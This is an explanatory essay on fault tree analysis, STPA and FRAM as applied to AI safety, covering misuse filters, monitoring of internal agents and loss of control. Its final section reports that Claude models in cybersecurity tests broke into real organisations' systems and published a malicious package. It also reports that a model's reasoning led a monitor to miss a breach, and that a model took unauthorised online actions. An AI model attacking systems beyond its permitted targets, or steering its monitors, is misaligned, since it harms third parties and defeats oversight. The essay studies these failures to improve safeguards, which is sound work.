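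Weather forecasters average several models, weighting each by how well it has predicted. Nobody can calculate such weights for models of AI catastrophes, because those models have no track record. Agreement between models also means little if they share an assumption, just as two filters add little protection if they share a flaw. Ranking responses to a risk is less demanding than estimating its size, because models that differ widely on the size can still agree on what to do.

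The hosted model allows a small test of this idea. The company compares hiring the monitoring staff with removing every filter failure except those from the shared flaw, using three versions of the network:

| Share of failures from the flaw (β) | Successes per 1,000 attempts now | With more monitoring staff | With the improved filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
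| 1 | 21.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |

The risk estimates in the second and third versions differ by a factor of more than three, but the staff are the better choice in both. The filter is the better choice only in the version with independent failures. The ranking changes when β is a little below 0.09, so the company needs to find out only whether β is above or below that value.

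## The systems-theoretic objection and STPA

In every version of the company's network, misuse succeeds because safeguards fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on the 1986 experiment with separately written programs, thinks this view of accidents is too narrow. She developed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents come from inadequate control rather than broken parts. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP.

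### Leveson's argument

Leveson's starting point is that an accident can happen even when no component fails. Suppose the company releases a new version of its hosted model. The training team assumes that the filter team will test the filter on it, and the filter team assumes that the training team already has. Both teams follow their instructions, and the model and the filter each meet their specifications, but nobody knows whether the filter works with the new model. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, explain that STAMP therefore treats safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts interact. An analyst can't work it out from the reliability of each part.

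Leveson also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because the analyst has to choose a first cause and the choice is arbitrary. An investigator of the Tempe collision could stop at the operator who looked away or go back to Uber's decision to put only one operator in each car, and each choice suggests a different remedy.

She concludes that safety is a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to keep a process within safe limits, and it needs feedback on whether those commands work. After an accident, the analyst asks which controller was supposed to keep the system within its limits and why it couldn't.

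### How fault tree analysts can reply

A fault tree's basic events can include more than broken parts. The valve in the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s example may be closed because a test is in progress. An analyst could add the event "nobody tests the filter on the new version" and put the two teams' assumptions beneath it under an AND gate. The dispute is therefore more about what an analyst will think of than about what a tree can contain. Fault tree analysts ask an open question, "what could cause this?", while STPA analysts ask a fixed set of questions about every command.

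STPA has arbitrary limits too, because the analyst must decide where the system ends. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around one AI developer, which leaves its competitors outside. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same sources. They argue that STPA makes such judgments open to inspection but doesn't remove them. Fault trees also leave these judgments in place but open to inspection, as the uncertain gates in ASI-PATH show.

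A more serious objection is that STPA gives no probabilities, so the company can't use it to estimate whether 3 or 13 in 1,000 misuse attempts succeed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, replies that expert judgment may be the best guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but developers still have to decide what to fix first.

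Long lists of hazards make this harder. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to do much of a modified STPA for an app that recommends walking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 before designing safeguards for three. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. This could reduce the expert labour that STPA requires, another common complaint, but people still have to judge which hazards matter.

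Showing that STPA finds more than other methods would require applying them all to the same system. Mylius cites an STPA pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This supports using a systematic method, but doesn't show that a fault tree of the same service would have missed the defects. Mylius also compares STPA with a published sketch of a safety case for the same AI deployment and finds causes that the sketch left implicit. But the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius concedes that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

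### The four steps on one AI deployment

Mylius analyzes an imagined deployment in which an AI company lets an agent run research experiments on its secret code, although nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The agent can read and change files and browse the web.

STPA begins with losses and hazards. Losses are outcomes that the people responsible can't accept, and hazards are system states that could lead to losses in bad conditions. Mylius lists six losses, including stolen intellectual property and lost productivity, and follows one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not send them such data.

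The analyst then draws the **control structure**, which shows who commands whom and what feedback each controller receives. Here it includes the "blue team" that maintains the safeguards, a weaker but trusted model that rates how suspicious the agent's work looks, and a human auditor. The agent is both a controller and a controlled process, since it gives commands to other software and receives them from people.

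Next come **unsafe control actions**. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways. For the blue team's command to shut down the agent, Mylius gives these answers:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent keeps running while data leak |
| What if somebody gives it wrongly? | The team shuts the agent down although nothing has leaked |
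| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem |

The last step is to write **loss scenarios**, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the blue team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish urgent research. The team wrongly believes that extra monitoring will be enough, and its security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In STPA, a controller's process model is its picture of what it controls, and in many loss scenarios that picture is wrong or out of date.

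The same questions can improve the hosted model's fault tree. Asking whether a command could last for the wrong length of time draws attention to accounts that staff close and then reopen too soon. Suppose monitoring catches 80 percent of attackers in time, but staff wrongly reopen a tenth of the accounts they closed, and those attackers finish. Monitoring then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and about 3.8 of 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 3.

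### Loss of control as a control problem

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses STAMP to sort the ways people might lose control of an AI system. It examines what could go wrong with each part of a simple control loop: the controller's rule for choosing commands, its process model, the process itself, the actuators that carry out commands, the sensors that report back, and the delays between them. For each part, it provides prompts about AI to help an analyst find causes. Its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

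The paper uses STAMP mainly because STAMP already explains accidents as losses of control. But sharing the term "loss of control" is weak evidence that the method fits, because people who worry about losing control of AI often mean a system that resists correction, while in STAMP the term also covers a thermostat that lets a room overheat. The paper doesn't try to solve alignment, and it leaves open whether the framework would apply to AI at or above human level. It also leaves systems with several AI agents, systems that change their own training, and systems with no single controller for later work.

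### Three methods for an internal coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues study a coding agent that an AI developer uses on its own software. The developer is a generic one, based on published safety frameworks, reports on models, and laws. In this setting, loss of control includes cases where the agent's changes can't be reversed in time to prevent serious harm.

They considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties, but set them aside because these methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. The lack of a trigger is a problem for event trees but not for fault trees. Analysts do often build fault trees from the failures of individual parts, but the gates don't require it.

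Their case against quantitative models is stronger. There is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. These problems would also affect the numbers in any fault tree for loss of control.

Instead, they used STPA with two related methods. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) examines a description of how a system should work and looks for incomplete or inconsistent control. Applied to the public documents, it produced about 50 items. Many concern safeguards that the documents describe but that may be inadequate, such as human review that may not keep up with the volume of code. The others include three patterns of missing information:

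- Four tasks have no named person or team in charge. They include assessing catastrophic risk and pausing a model when confidence in it drops.
- Four safeguards, including sandboxing, enforce policies, but the documents don't say who writes those policies and keeps them up to date.
- A safety executive can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has the matching power to reduce its use.

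The study's table weakens the last finding, because it lists the same executive as able to restrict the scope of deployment. Still, no one is identified as able to pause a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues also stress that a developer may have people in charge of these tasks without naming them publicly.

The STPA analysis covered the command to stop the agent. Where a developer has published the delay, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, so the safety team may not stop the agent until it has done harm. The review may be late because the warning reached the team late or because the team needed approval to act. The hosted model's fault tree already includes this failure as "account monitoring acts too late" and shows how much it matters. STPA adds the reasons for the delay.

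FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), developed by Erik Hollnagel, looks for accidents that arise when ordinary variations in people's work combine. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways that safeguards could erode without any of them failing outright:

- **Drift:** staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while review rules stay the same as the agent writes more code. The same pressures weaken every safeguard at once.
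- **A new model:** the developer upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
- **Saturation:** the agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- **Anchoring:** a reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently.

Drift can add up even when each change is small. If it raised the failure probabilities of the hosted model's three safeguards by half, to 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3, about 7.7 of 1,000 attempts would succeed instead of 3. An analyst can calculate this increase with a fault tree, but only if they think to update all three probabilities.

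Carlucci and colleagues couldn't establish from public documents whether any of these patterns occurs at a real developer. A FRAM analysis should start from observing how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. For the same reason, they didn't rank the hazards. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. They used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and they present them as candidates rather than a complete list.

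### The Anthropic evaluation breaches

In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test asked a model to find hidden data in a fictional network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test machines online. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse so that the tests could measure their full abilities.

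Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

As a fault tree, the case might look like this. The tree is an illustration drawn after the event, and Anthropic did not publish one:

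```
Model breaks into a real organisation's systems
└── AND
    ├── Test machines are online
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Misunderstanding leaves the connection open
    │       └── Nobody checks the connection before the test
    ├── Model attacks a real system
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── It lacks good evidence that the system is real
    │       ├── It disregards evidence that the system is real
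    │       └── It knows the system is real but assumes it is a target
    ├── Nobody stops the attack
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Usual misuse safeguards are off
    │       └── Nobody monitors the run as it happens
    └── The organisation's own defences fail
```

Under the tree's AND gates, either a check of the connection or the usual safeguards would have been enough to prevent the breach. Changing the model is harder, because the developer has to address all three reasons for attacking a real system.

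An analyst can also put some numbers in the tree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a simulated test based on the breaches, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. If real behaviour matched these rates, switching to a newer model would cut this part of the risk by about 60 percent, while isolating the machines would remove the route. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

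As a control structure, also an illustration, the same case has three controllers:

| Controller | Control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Starts the test without the usual safeguards | The machines are isolated | A check of the connection and live monitoring |
| Irregular | Sets up the test machines | Unaware that the machines are wrongly online | A check of the connection |
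| Claude | Attacks systems to find the data | Told that it has no internet access | A list of permitted targets |

The table shows more clearly than the tree that one mistake weakened several protections. Running without safeguards was acceptable only if the machines were isolated, and the same mistake about isolation went into Claude's instructions. The tree makes the open connection and the missing safeguards look like separate events that happened to coincide.

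An analyst using the control structure would also examine how late the feedback came. Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even monitoring with a half-hour delay would probably have left time to intervene. Anthropic discovered the July cases up to three months later, and found a fourth breach, from January, only in August. The table doesn't show how much risk faster feedback would remove, or whether it would help more than better isolation.

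At first, the case seemed to fit Leveson's argument well. In July, Anthropic described the breaches as mainly an operational failure, in which models did what the test asked while holding a false belief about their surroundings. In September, it wrote that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes their behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning that favoured the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

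To test this, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model acknowledge more possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In STPA's terms, the fault lay partly in its process model and partly in how it chose its actions. An analyst applying either method to the July account could easily have missed this, because both methods need evidence about the model that they can't produce.

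Anthropic's tests also lend some support to one of the FRAM patterns. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This resembles the human reviewer anchored by an agent's explanation. The monitor can't stop the run it reads, but it could reveal the problem before the next test. An analyst who added this review to the tree would need to include "the monitor accepts the model's explanation" as a way it could fail.

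These findings come from Anthropic itself, which has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The comparison of methods is also made in hindsight. Before the breaches, an STPA analyst might have asked whether a test could start before anyone had confirmed that the machines were isolated, and a careful fault tree analyst might have included "isolation fails" as a basic event. We can't tell from this case which of them would have found the problem first.

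Some tests also deliberately give the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 such access and the model took unauthorised actions online. To cover that case, the tree needs an OR gate with the open connection and deliberate access as its inputs. The control structure needs someone who sets limits on what the model may do online, and it needs feedback that shows when the model exceeds them.
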